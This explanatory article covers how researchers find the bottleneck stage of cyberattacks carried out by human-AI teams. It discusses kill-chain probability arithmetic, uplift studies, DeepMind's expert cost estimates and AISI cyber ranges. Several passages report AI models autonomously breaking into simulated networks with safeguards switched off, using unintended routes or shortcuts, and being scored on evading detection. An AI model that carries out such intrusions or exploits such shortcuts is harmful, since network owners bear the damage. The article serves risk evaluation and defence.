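# Finding the step that holds back human-AI teams in hazardous tasks

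## What makes one step the bottleneck

Breaking into a company's network, developing a software exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) and carrying out illicit laboratory work each take a series of steps, and failure at any step can end the attempt. General-purpose AI models now help with some of these steps. A model may write working code in minutes but be of little use for physical tasks. Much of this work is therefore done by a team in which a person does some steps and an AI system does others.

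Researchers, AI companies and governments study human-AI teams in hazardous tasks because the harm usually depends on someone finishing the whole project. If a model performs nine of ten steps very well but the person using it still fails at the tenth, the model adds little danger. A modest improvement at the tenth step can then matter more than a large improvement anywhere else. That step is the bottleneck, the stage whose low success rate or high cost most limits the whole chain for a given team. Identifying it helps defenders decide where to focus and developers decide which abilities to test for. People disagree about whether it should also determine when a developer has to add stronger safeguards.

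### The attack chain

An attack chain, or kill chain, is the sequence of stages an attacker must complete to cause the intended harm. A stage is a named phase of the chain, and a step is a smaller task within it. The term "kill chain" comes from US military targeting doctrine, where the stages are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the chain to computer intrusions. Its seven stages are reconnaissance (choosing and researching a target), weaponization (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation (running the attacker's code), installation of a lasting foothold, command and control (a channel back to the attacker), and actions on objectives, most often stealing data.

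The purpose was defensive. Incident response at the time mostly began after a break-in and treated it as the result of one fixable flaw. Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that an intruder must succeed at every stage, so that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". A new exploit fails if the defenders already block its delivery. Their example was three attempts by the same attacker over seven months. In the first, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In the second, the attacker kept the exploit but changed the packaging and the delivery, and got past the defences that had worked the first time. At least one defence still held in each attempt, and by the third the defenders had several in a row.

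MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a more detailed companion to the kill chain. It catalogues what attackers have done, based mostly on public incident reports. A tactic is the reason for an action, and a technique is how the attacker carries it out (MITRE, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK®*, 2018). The October 2026 version has 227 techniques under 15 tactics for company networks alone, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list AI-enabled techniques among the additions.

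The kill chain and ATT&CK both divide an attack into named parts, but an intruder needs every stage of the kill chain, in a fixed order, while ATT&CK's tactics have no order and a given intrusion may skip several. To calculate with ATT&CK, an analyst must therefore first decide which tactics a particular attack requires. ATT&CK also has gaps because its sources are incomplete. Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.

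### Multiplying the stages

Economists have described the same structure in ordinary production. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the parts that malfunctioned in cold weather and caused the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components, to explode. In Kremer's model, a product needs many tasks, and a worker's skill is the average share of the product's value that survives when that worker does a task. These shares multiply, so skill at one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. Quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this reasoning to machines. It concludes that what matters is where the bottlenecks are and how automation changes the work around them, so the average share of tasks a machine can do is the wrong measure.

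In engineering terms, a chain of this kind is an AND-gate. Every stage must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If four stages have success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the whole chain succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.6% of the time. Doubling any one of these rates would double the result, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the stages with low rates have much more room to improve than those with high rates.

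| Stage | Success rate | Whole chain if this stage never failed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 4.0% | 1.11-fold |
| Second | 0.8 | 4.5% | 1.25-fold |
| Third | 0.5 | 7.2% | 2-fold |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 36% | 10-fold |

An AI system that perfected all of the first three stages would raise the chain's success rate to only 10%, while one that perfected just the fourth would raise it to 36%.

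Many stages offer more than one route through. Such a stage acts as an OR-gate, failing only if every route fails. Suppose the fourth stage gains a second, independent route that works with probability 0.3. Both routes fail with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the stage now succeeds with probability 0.37 and the whole chain with probability of about 0.13. A third independent route, also at 0.3, would raise the stage to 0.56, making the third stage, still at 0.5, the bottleneck. Extra routes add little if the same obstacle blocks them all.

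Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use both gates to model cyberattacks, with the OR-gate for the stage where attackers first get into a network. They define each stage's probability as the chance of success given that all earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying the probabilities is exact. Multiplying gives the wrong answer when researchers test everyone on each stage separately and use the average success rates. For example, if half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of four stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed at each 10% of the time, the average at every stage is 50%, and four such averages multiply to about 6%. The true figure is about 33%, because nearly all the attackers who reach the later stages are skilled. Anterola and colleagues list ignoring such correlations as one of their simplifications.

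Where the analyst divides the stages also affects which one looks like the bottleneck. If the fourth stage of the example, which has a 0.1 chance of success, is split into four equally likely steps, each succeeds about 0.56 of the time. The third stage, at 0.5, then has the lowest number in the chain and could be mistaken for the bottleneck. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses the tradeoffs of splitting stages. Small steps are easier for experts to estimate and match existing tests of AI models better. But they also force the analyst to spell out particular routes, and the list will miss some real ones. Different experts may also picture different routes for the same step, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that someone would carry out. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate the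 step, and they leave out steps that an attacker could do without.

Murray and colleagues look for bottlenecks mainly by how likely each stage is to succeed, whereas Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, look for stages that require a lot of time, effort or knowledge from the attacker. The two approaches often identify the same stage, but they can differ when the attacker can easily retry after a failure. A stage that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, while a stage that always works but takes a specialist six months stops everyone who lacks the specialist or the time. Real retries are seldom independent or without risk to the attacker. Hutchins and colleagues emphasised this because every repeated attempt gives the defenders another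 chance to recognise the attacker.

### A person and an AI together

So far, each stage has had one success rate, as if a single attacker did everything. When two team members are good at different things, their combined result can be far from what either achieves alone. In a three-step task, again with invented numbers, a novice (someone without training in the field) has success rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, while an AI system has rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The table adds an expert for comparison, and in both teams the better performer takes each step.

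| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| AI alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.2% |
| Novice with AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43% |
| Expert alone | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 33% |
| Expert with AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 68% |

Testing the AI alone would give 7.2% and testing the novice alone would give 1.2%, and neither result would lead anyone to expect the 43%. The bottleneck also changes with who is doing the task. For the novice working alone, it is step 2, which the AI does well. For the novice with the AI, it is step 3, which the person does. If an expert replaces the novice, the bottleneck becomes step 2, which the AI does and the expert cannot do better. The step that holds the team back therefore cannot be identified without specifying who the human is.

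The 43% is a best case because it assumes that the novice knows, at each step, whether to trust the AI or themselves. A novice who tossed a coin each time would finish the task about 8.7% of the time, hardly better than the AI alone. The figure also assumes that passing work back and forth takes no extra time or effort, and that the person can pick up a task halfway through without doing any worse. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), an economic study of ordinary jobs, explains why a sensible team might not give each step to whoever does it best. When an AI runs several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the final output. Taking back a step in the middle, even one the person does better, means stopping the run and adding another check. If the AI is reliable enough at that step, it makes sense to leave the step to the AI. So who performs a step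 in practice doesn't always show who performs it better.

### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. In the example, the novice goes from 1.2% to 43%, and the expert from 33% to 68%. The novice improves 36-fold and the expert about twofold, but in percentage points their gains are much closer, at 42 and 35. Both measures are correct, but a study that reports only the ratio can leave a very different impression from one that reports only the percentage-point gain.

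Organisations use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a paper from the research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies an improvement, but the treatment effect that a trial estimates can be zero or negative, for example if the AI misleads its users.

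An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was compared. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the AI system, and estimate uplift from the difference between the groups. If the comparison group can use a search engine and an older AI model, the newer model will seem to add less than if that group has a textbook. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that many company thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI help. They also warn that members of the comparison group may secretly use AI, which would shrink the measured difference.

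The population matters just as much, because a result for novices does not carry over to experts (see the table). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, observes that its members' rules on cyberattacks concentrate on help for low-skilled people and generally pass over highly skilled, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the greatest harm. There is no firm evidence that novices always gain more. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using estimates from human experts and from AI models standing in for experts. They found that AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. AI can also change more than success rates. The same study counts making more attacks and attacking better-defended targets as separate forms of uplift, and an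 expert whose success rate does not improve may still make many more attempts.

### Four reasons a step stays human

A human-gated step goes ahead only if a person does, checks or approves it. In the novice's team, the person does step 3 because the AI fails at it nine times out of ten. People tend to assume that a step is human-gated because the AI can't do it. This is also the easiest reason to test, since researchers can let the model try the step without help and count the failures. The result applies only to the model and tools tested, and a later model may do the step easily.

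In other cases the AI can do the step, but someone has to check the result before relying on it. Demirer and colleagues call a step "augmented" when a person reviews the AI's output and "automated" when the output goes straight into the next step. Checking takes knowledge that a novice may not have. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes volunteers who were badly confused when their AI assistant made up details about the laboratory equipment. Someone who already knew the equipment would probably have noticed the errors. Even when the model and its errors are the same, checking can therefore be easy for an expert but the bottleneck for a beginner.

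A person may also keep a step because they want to decide. At an authorisation gate, the person chooses whether to proceed, though the AI may be able to do the work before and after that decision, and perhaps make the decision too. The person might be cautious, or might not want to hand over a choice whose consequences they will have to live with. Such a gate goes away when the person stops asking for it, which requires no advance in AI.

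Finally, some steps require manual work, materials or access. A language model cannot hold a pipette or sign for a delivery. Good instructions may still help the person doing the manual work, but only up to a point, because part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Experiments are needed to show how far an AI system can coach someone through that part, and the answer may differ between kinds of manual work.

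When an incident log shows a person approving each new stage of an intrusion before the AI carries it out, the person may have been making up for a weakness in the model, checking its work, or keeping the decision for themselves. The log would look much the same in each case, so a human approval is, on its own, weak evidence that the AI could not have continued without it. Testing the model without the person can show whether it was able to continue alone, but not why the attacker chose to stay involved.

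## Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis of cyberattacks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind published the first detailed public attempt to work out which stages of a cyberattack hold attackers back, and whether AI could change that. Earlier tests mostly gave a model separate security puzzles and counted how many it solved. Rodriguez and colleagues objected that such a score gives defenders little to act on. If a model is good at taking software apart to see how it works, defenders might need new protections, new emergency procedures or nothing at all, depending on how much that skill matters in a real attack. The researchers therefore tried to link each test to a stage of an attack and to the resources an attacker needs for that stage.

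### The cost-collapse argument

Finding an unknown flaw in software can take specialists months, so most people can't carry out attacks that depend on one. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from advanced AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the resources needed for stages like this. Less skilled attackers could then attempt attacks they couldn't before, and skilled ones could attack more often.

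The times taken by the steps of an attack add up, whereas their success rates multiply. Suppose an attack takes 100 working days (the numbers are invented): 60 to develop an exploit, 25 to move through the network unnoticed and 15 for everything else. An AI system that cuts the exploit work by 90% brings the total down to 46 days. One that eliminates the 15 days of other work only brings it down to 85. Once the exploit takes 6 days, moving through the network unnoticed takes the longest and becomes the new bottleneck.

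To follow such changes, Rodriguez and colleagues borrowed an idea from the measurement of inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and the researchers proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. Their method is to choose representative attack chains, find the costly stages in each, test AI models on those stages, and combine the results into a single score.

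To choose the basket of attacks, the researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected. They favoured attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. They chose seven types, including phishing (deceptive messages), malware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working) and attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws. The recorded attempts come from almost every stage of the kill chain, from researching a target to sorting through stolen documents. They are good evidence of what attackers want help with, but weaker evidence of how much AI helped them. They also include only the misuse that Google noticed.

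The researchers considered how much time, effort and knowledge each stage requires, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. The tests should then measure how much AI reduces these demands, for example by comparing how long people take with and without the model. A weighted average across attack types gives what they call a cost differential score.

Averaging across attack types is questionable because attackers can choose which type to use. If AI made one of the seven types 80% cheaper and left the rest alone, the unweighted average cost would fall by only 11%, but an attacker who could use any of the seven would switch to the cheaper one. The choice between attack types is an OR-gate, so the cheapest type matters more than the average. The paper's headline results avoid this problem because they are success rates on individual tests.

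### How ten experts priced thirteen attacks

The first list of possible bottlenecks came from incident timelines compiled by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that helps organisations recover from break-ins. For attacks through unknown flaws, the list included finding the flaw, developing the exploit, using it before the software maker issues a fix, keeping it secret and choosing targets. These steps make up most of such an attack, so the list alone could not show which one mattered most.

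Rodriguez and colleagues therefore asked ten offensive security experts at Google, who specialise in attacking systems, to estimate what each stage of a past attack would cost. They selected thirteen exceptionally damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. The attacks included Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax.

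Each expert took two attacks. For every stage, they estimated the working days and direct spending that a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat what the attackers had done. They gave a range and said how confident they were. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the figures. Seven attacks had two estimators, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their estimates. The other six had one estimator, and a second expert commented anonymously.

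A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the cost. This is a low threshold because the kill chain has seven stages, so if the cost were spread evenly, each would have about 14% and all seven would qualify. The rule helps exclude stages that cost almost nothing, but it doesn't identify the one stage that most limits an attack.

Ten people from one company, with one or two estimating each attack, can probably tell a stage that takes months from one that takes days, but finer distinctions need more estimators. Letting experts revise their estimates after reading a colleague's reasoning catches errors but makes their agreement less informative. Attackers rarely publish accounts of their attacks, so there is little to check the estimates against.

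Because the bottleneck depends on the attacker, the study shows only where an expert's effort goes, not where a novice would get stuck. The sample also leaves out attacks that failed early. If most would-be attackers give up at a certain stage, the few who got past it may have been unusually good at it, so the stage would seem to take little effort.

### The test of Gemini 2.0 Flash

The researchers and outside organisations built 50 new challenges, so that the model could not have seen the answers in its training data. In each one, the model had 30 turns to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. Some challenges were about a single flaw, some required the model to avoid detection, and some involved several connected machines.

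An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or about 16%.

An earlier version of the paper gave the total as 11 and reported success rates of 40% for operational security (staying hidden), 30% for malware development, 11% for reconnaissance and 6.25% for vulnerability exploitation. These percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges. One more success in vulnerability exploitation would have lifted it above reconnaissance, so the order of the two weakest skills means little. The high score for staying hidden is more interesting because Rodriguez and colleagues complained that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected the stages where attackers avoid detection and keep their access,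 even though AI might help a good deal in those stages.

They concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a high-impact one, and that AI was mainly giving attackers more speed and scale. In a summary for general readers, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) specified that this applied to the models of the time "in isolation". That qualification matters because the challenges tested the model without a human partner. A model that fails 38 of 50 challenges could still save an expert several days on the other 12, and the scores don't measure the time saved.

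Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives the following, more recent results for the same 12 hard challenges.

| Model | Hard challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 |

Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the eleven challenges it solved, but Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. The newer models may also have had better tools and more attempts, so the table doesn't isolate the improvement in the models themselves.

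The speed of the change undermines one use of the framework. The trade publication SecurityWeek, in *Google DeepMind Unveils Framework to Exploit AI's Cyber Weaknesses*, took the unsolved challenges as a guide to where defence should be most effective, because attackers are probably working without AI's help where AI fails. That guide would have included all 12 hard challenges in March 2025 but only one eight months later. Even where the model still fails a step, a human partner may be able to do it.

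### What an estimate of cost can miss

Cost is a reasonable measure when attackers can pay for more of whatever they lack. It works less well when a step is impossible for a particular team. If an attack needs someone with physical access to a building, and nobody on the team has it, the number of working days the step would take is irrelevant. A study that estimates the step's cost for a capable expert will still arrive at a finite figure, perhaps a small one, and the step may not appear among the bottlenecks.

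Decisions are an even clearer case. An attacker may need only minutes to approve each new stage of an intrusion, which adds almost nothing to a total measured in working days, yet the attack stops if nobody approves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, has published a guide to testing AI models called *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. It lists the bottleneck that a model removes or weakens and the human interventions and physical constraints that remain as separate things to assess. The DeepMind study deals mainly with the first.

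Relying on past attacks causes another problem. The most recent of the thirteen dates from 2023, and the experts estimated the cost of each as if no AI were available. That is the right baseline for asking what AI might save, but working with AI also creates work that those attackers didn't have, such as checking the model's output. The estimates leave this work out. An AI-assisted team might need only an afternoon for stages that used to take months, and spend most of its time on tasks the study doesn't include.

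The cost approach still has an advantage over a simple list of what AI can and can't do. A model that can't complete a stage alone may save an attacker most of the work in it, and a test scored only as pass or fail wouldn't show this.

### Whether the framework has kept up

Rodriguez and colleagues anticipated the objection that their attacks would become outdated. They describe the basket as evolving and intend it to include expected attacks as well as past ones. They also promised to keep updating the chains, the bottleneck analysis and the tests. By November 2025 Google had updated the tests. It expected the original challenges to become too easy, so it commissioned a harder set in which a model must get through several stages in a row, as in a real attack. The new set still covers the same seven types of attack that the researchers proposed in March.

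Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set but completed none of the 13 in the new one. The new challenges are both longer and more realistic, so it isn't certain which change caused the failures. Length alone could explain much of the gap, partly because Google allows between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counts it as solved if any one succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds at each stage 20% of the time. In ten attempts at a single stage, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But it would complete four such stages in a row only 0.16% of the time, and ten runs would raise the chance to only about 1.6%. A model can therefore "solve" nearly every stage separately and still almost never finish the chain. For an AI working alone, reliability across stages becomes the bottleneck. A person who notices a failed stage and has the model try again could remove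 much of that bottleneck.

Google has also changed its bottleneck analysis slightly, and its account of the case studies now includes an estimate of how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate, alongside what the stage costs. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also accounts for the cost of running the AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but remained below the level at which Google considers the added risk severe. Its Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on each problem, did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the testers included the cost of that computation. An attacker choosing between AI and human labour would have to make a similar calculation.

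The result on the harder challenges is also out of date, since the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has reported that newer models completed whole attacks on simulated company networks unaided. The larger gap is in the case studies, where researchers would need to add attacks in which AI did much of the work. To find the steps that take a human-AI team the most time, they would also need to record how long the people spent checking the AI's output, correcting it and deciding what to do next.

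## Simulated network intrusions and expert estimates

The DeepMind researchers looked for bottlenecks by estimating what each stage of an attack costs. Other researchers let an AI system attempt a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attack or defence, and see where it fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from three ranges since April 2026. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead asked experts how much AI raises an attacker's chances of success at each stage. One stage that stood out in their results was breaking into the network, which AISI's first two ranges skip.

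### Counting how far each attempt gets

On a cyber range, testers record which steps each attempt completed. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a four-stage chain (the numbers are invented).

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that passed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Second | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Third | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Fourth | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The third stage is the bottleneck. Each stage's success rate includes only the attempts that reached that stage, so multiplying the four rates gives exactly the 30% of attempts that finished. This avoids the error that comes from testing everyone on each stage separately and multiplying the averages.

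The last row shows the method's weakness. Only three attempts reached the fourth stage, and all three would succeed there one time in twenty even if the true success rate were just 37%. There is always the least evidence about the stages after the bottleneck, and there is none if no attempt gets past it.

AISI ran into this problem with "Cooling Tower", a range about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, failed to complete the range in the spring of 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test didn't show whether it could attack industrial systems. A newer version of the model later completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

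### The Last Ones

AISI's best-documented range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and the model starts without any login details. To succeed, it has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database, and get the data out.

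However, the model begins with a connection to the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both of the early ranges as attacks in which someone has already gained initial access. Anterola and colleagues note that this starting point is the same every time so that results are comparable. As a result, no attempt can fail at getting in. AISI's staff also choose the target, connect the model to it and tell the model to attack, all of which an attacker would have to do or arrange in a real intrusion.

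The Last Ones is also easier than a real company network because nobody defends it during the attack and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded from the first results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. Anterola and colleagues consider the range the best public stand-in for the abilities that company thresholds describe, and they use it in their proposal for common thresholds. But they don't treat it as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

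AISI reports the average number of steps completed per attempt and the number of attempts that finished all 32. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reused AISI's data, instead measures progress by nine milestones, each covering three or four steps on average. Milestones are a convenient common format for comparing very different tests, which the study needed to do. They are less precise for finding a bottleneck, because the model could have stopped at any step within a milestone.

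Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10.

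With only ten attempts per version, the results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time even if both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% success rate. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which each test a particular skill, but at that time it finished only 30% of its attempts at The Last Ones. The puzzles and The Last Ones differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much chaining steps together lowers the success rate. Gemini 3 Pro's results on Google's two sets of challenges followed the same pattern.

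### Equal averages, different bottlenecks

Two models can complete the same number of steps on average but differ greatly in how often they finish. All three models in this invented example average 22 of 32 steps.

| | How ten attempts ended | Average steps | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | All stopped after step 22 | 22 | 0 of 10 |
| Model B | Two finished, four stopped after step 20 and four after step 19 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
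| Model C | Six finished and four stopped after step 7 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Model A can't do step 23. Model C sometimes fails at step 8 but always finishes if it gets past that step. An attacker working with model C could start again after a failure, and two independent attempts would give an 84% chance of finishing at least once. Starting again wouldn't help an attacker working with model A, who would need a person who can do step 23. Even then, the model might fail at step 24, which it has never reached.

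The published figures for the first version of Mythos Preview allow a similar calculation. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three finished attempts account for 96 of those, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average. Most of the six-step gap between the two models comes from the three finished attempts.

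The seven attempts averaged 18 steps, but some may have ended early and others close to the finish. Finding the bottleneck requires the stopping point of each attempt, which the averages and completion counts don't give.

The steps also differ in size. Twenty hours over 32 steps averages about 38 minutes per step, but one step may take an expert five minutes and another several hours. A model that has completed half of the steps may have done much more or much less than half of the work.

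### When more computing removes the stall

AISI ends an attempt when the model has used up its token budget, which limits how much text the model can process. A token is a word or part of a word. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Models were still making progress at that limit, and AISI expects that larger budgets would take them further.

Some of the recorded stalls may therefore be places where the budget ran out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting a step right on each independent try, and each try uses 5 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, it has two tries and a 19% chance of passing. With 100 million, it has twenty tries and an 88% chance. If the model can't do a step at all, its chance is zero with any budget. The two kinds of step are hard to tell apart with the smaller budget, because the model usually fails at both.

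A stall of this kind disappeared in AISI's collection of shorter tasks when AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 had already succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under that limit, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

The budget also makes late steps look harder than they are. A model that has used 90 million tokens on the first 24 steps has only 10 million left for step 25. If it stops there, the cause may be how many tokens it used on the earlier steps.

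AISI ran OpenAI's older GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, but ran the newest models up to 100 million. Comparing GPT-4o's final score with that of Mythos Preview would credit the newer model with the effect of a token budget ten times as large. It is fairer to compare models at the same number of tokens. Sample sizes also vary. For three of the models between these two, AISI has fifteen attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five that continued to 100 million.

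An attacker can get past some stalls by paying for more tokens, so those stalls hold back only teams that are short of money. If the model can't do a step at any budget, that step holds back every team that has nobody else to do it.

### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026, The Last Ones was too easy for the best models. AISI had built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the hardest was "Zero Energy". Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no weaknesses planted for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, as a real company's might.

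AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, using routes the designers had not intended. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

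Three conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using the same models would not get the same help. No security team was watching the network. A mistake in setting up the range also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. If that access let the models skip a hard step, the test missed a possible bottleneck and made the range look easier than it was.

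Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of reliability, because that result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true success rate were below about 78%. But a range that a model always completes can't show where that model's bottleneck is, because no stage stops it. The testers can still compare how long each stage takes or how much it costs.

The jump from no successes to all of them could have more than one explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked one essential ability that the newer models have, or it may have been a little too unreliable at every step. In a chain of 30 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only 4% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 86%. A person might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol finish by supplying a single missing ability, but would have had to watch for errors throughout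 if the model was unreliable everywhere. The number of completed runs isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a record of where each failed run stopped probably would be.

AISI foresaw in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the best models from one another. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) reached a similar view in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, after comparing AI agents with people in offensive operations. They argue that tests now probably need defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are, so a stage that is the bottleneck against a good security team might cause no trouble against a poor one.

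Evading detection is the obvious candidate for the next bottleneck. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested the model on separate skills and reports a success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection. This weakness hardly matters on an unmonitored network, but on a closely monitored one it could decide whether the attack makes any progress. An experienced human partner who knows what defenders look for might then add more than the range results suggest.

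### What SaferAI asked its experts

The SaferAI study covers the nine kinds of cyberattack mentioned earlier, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each one, Murray and colleagues estimated the expected damage per year by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised the attempts per group to 12 and the success rate to 3%, the total would be $36 million.

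Murray and colleagues calculated the success rate of each kind of attack from its stages. They listed the ATT&CK tactics that the attack requires and multiplied their probabilities, each conditional on the tactic before it. They based the rates without AI on incident data, case studies and expert review. To predict how AI would change these rates, they used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again.

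The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered a ransomware attack (one using malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on a small company by a group in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers. They estimated how likely the group would be to get through a given stage of the attack at each of several levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest task the AI system could solve in a standard set of tests. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Professional forecasters then led an online discussion, after which the experts made their final estimates.

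For one kind of attack with ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert must give 50 estimates per round. To save time, the researchers skipped any stage that was already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI. This is sensible because raising such a stage's chance of success to 100% would make the whole attack at most 1.18 times as likely to succeed.

To combine the answers, a computer ran the same calculation many times. Each time, it picked an expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculated the damage. Using one expert's values at a time avoids mixing one expert's optimism about phishing with another's pessimism about everything else.

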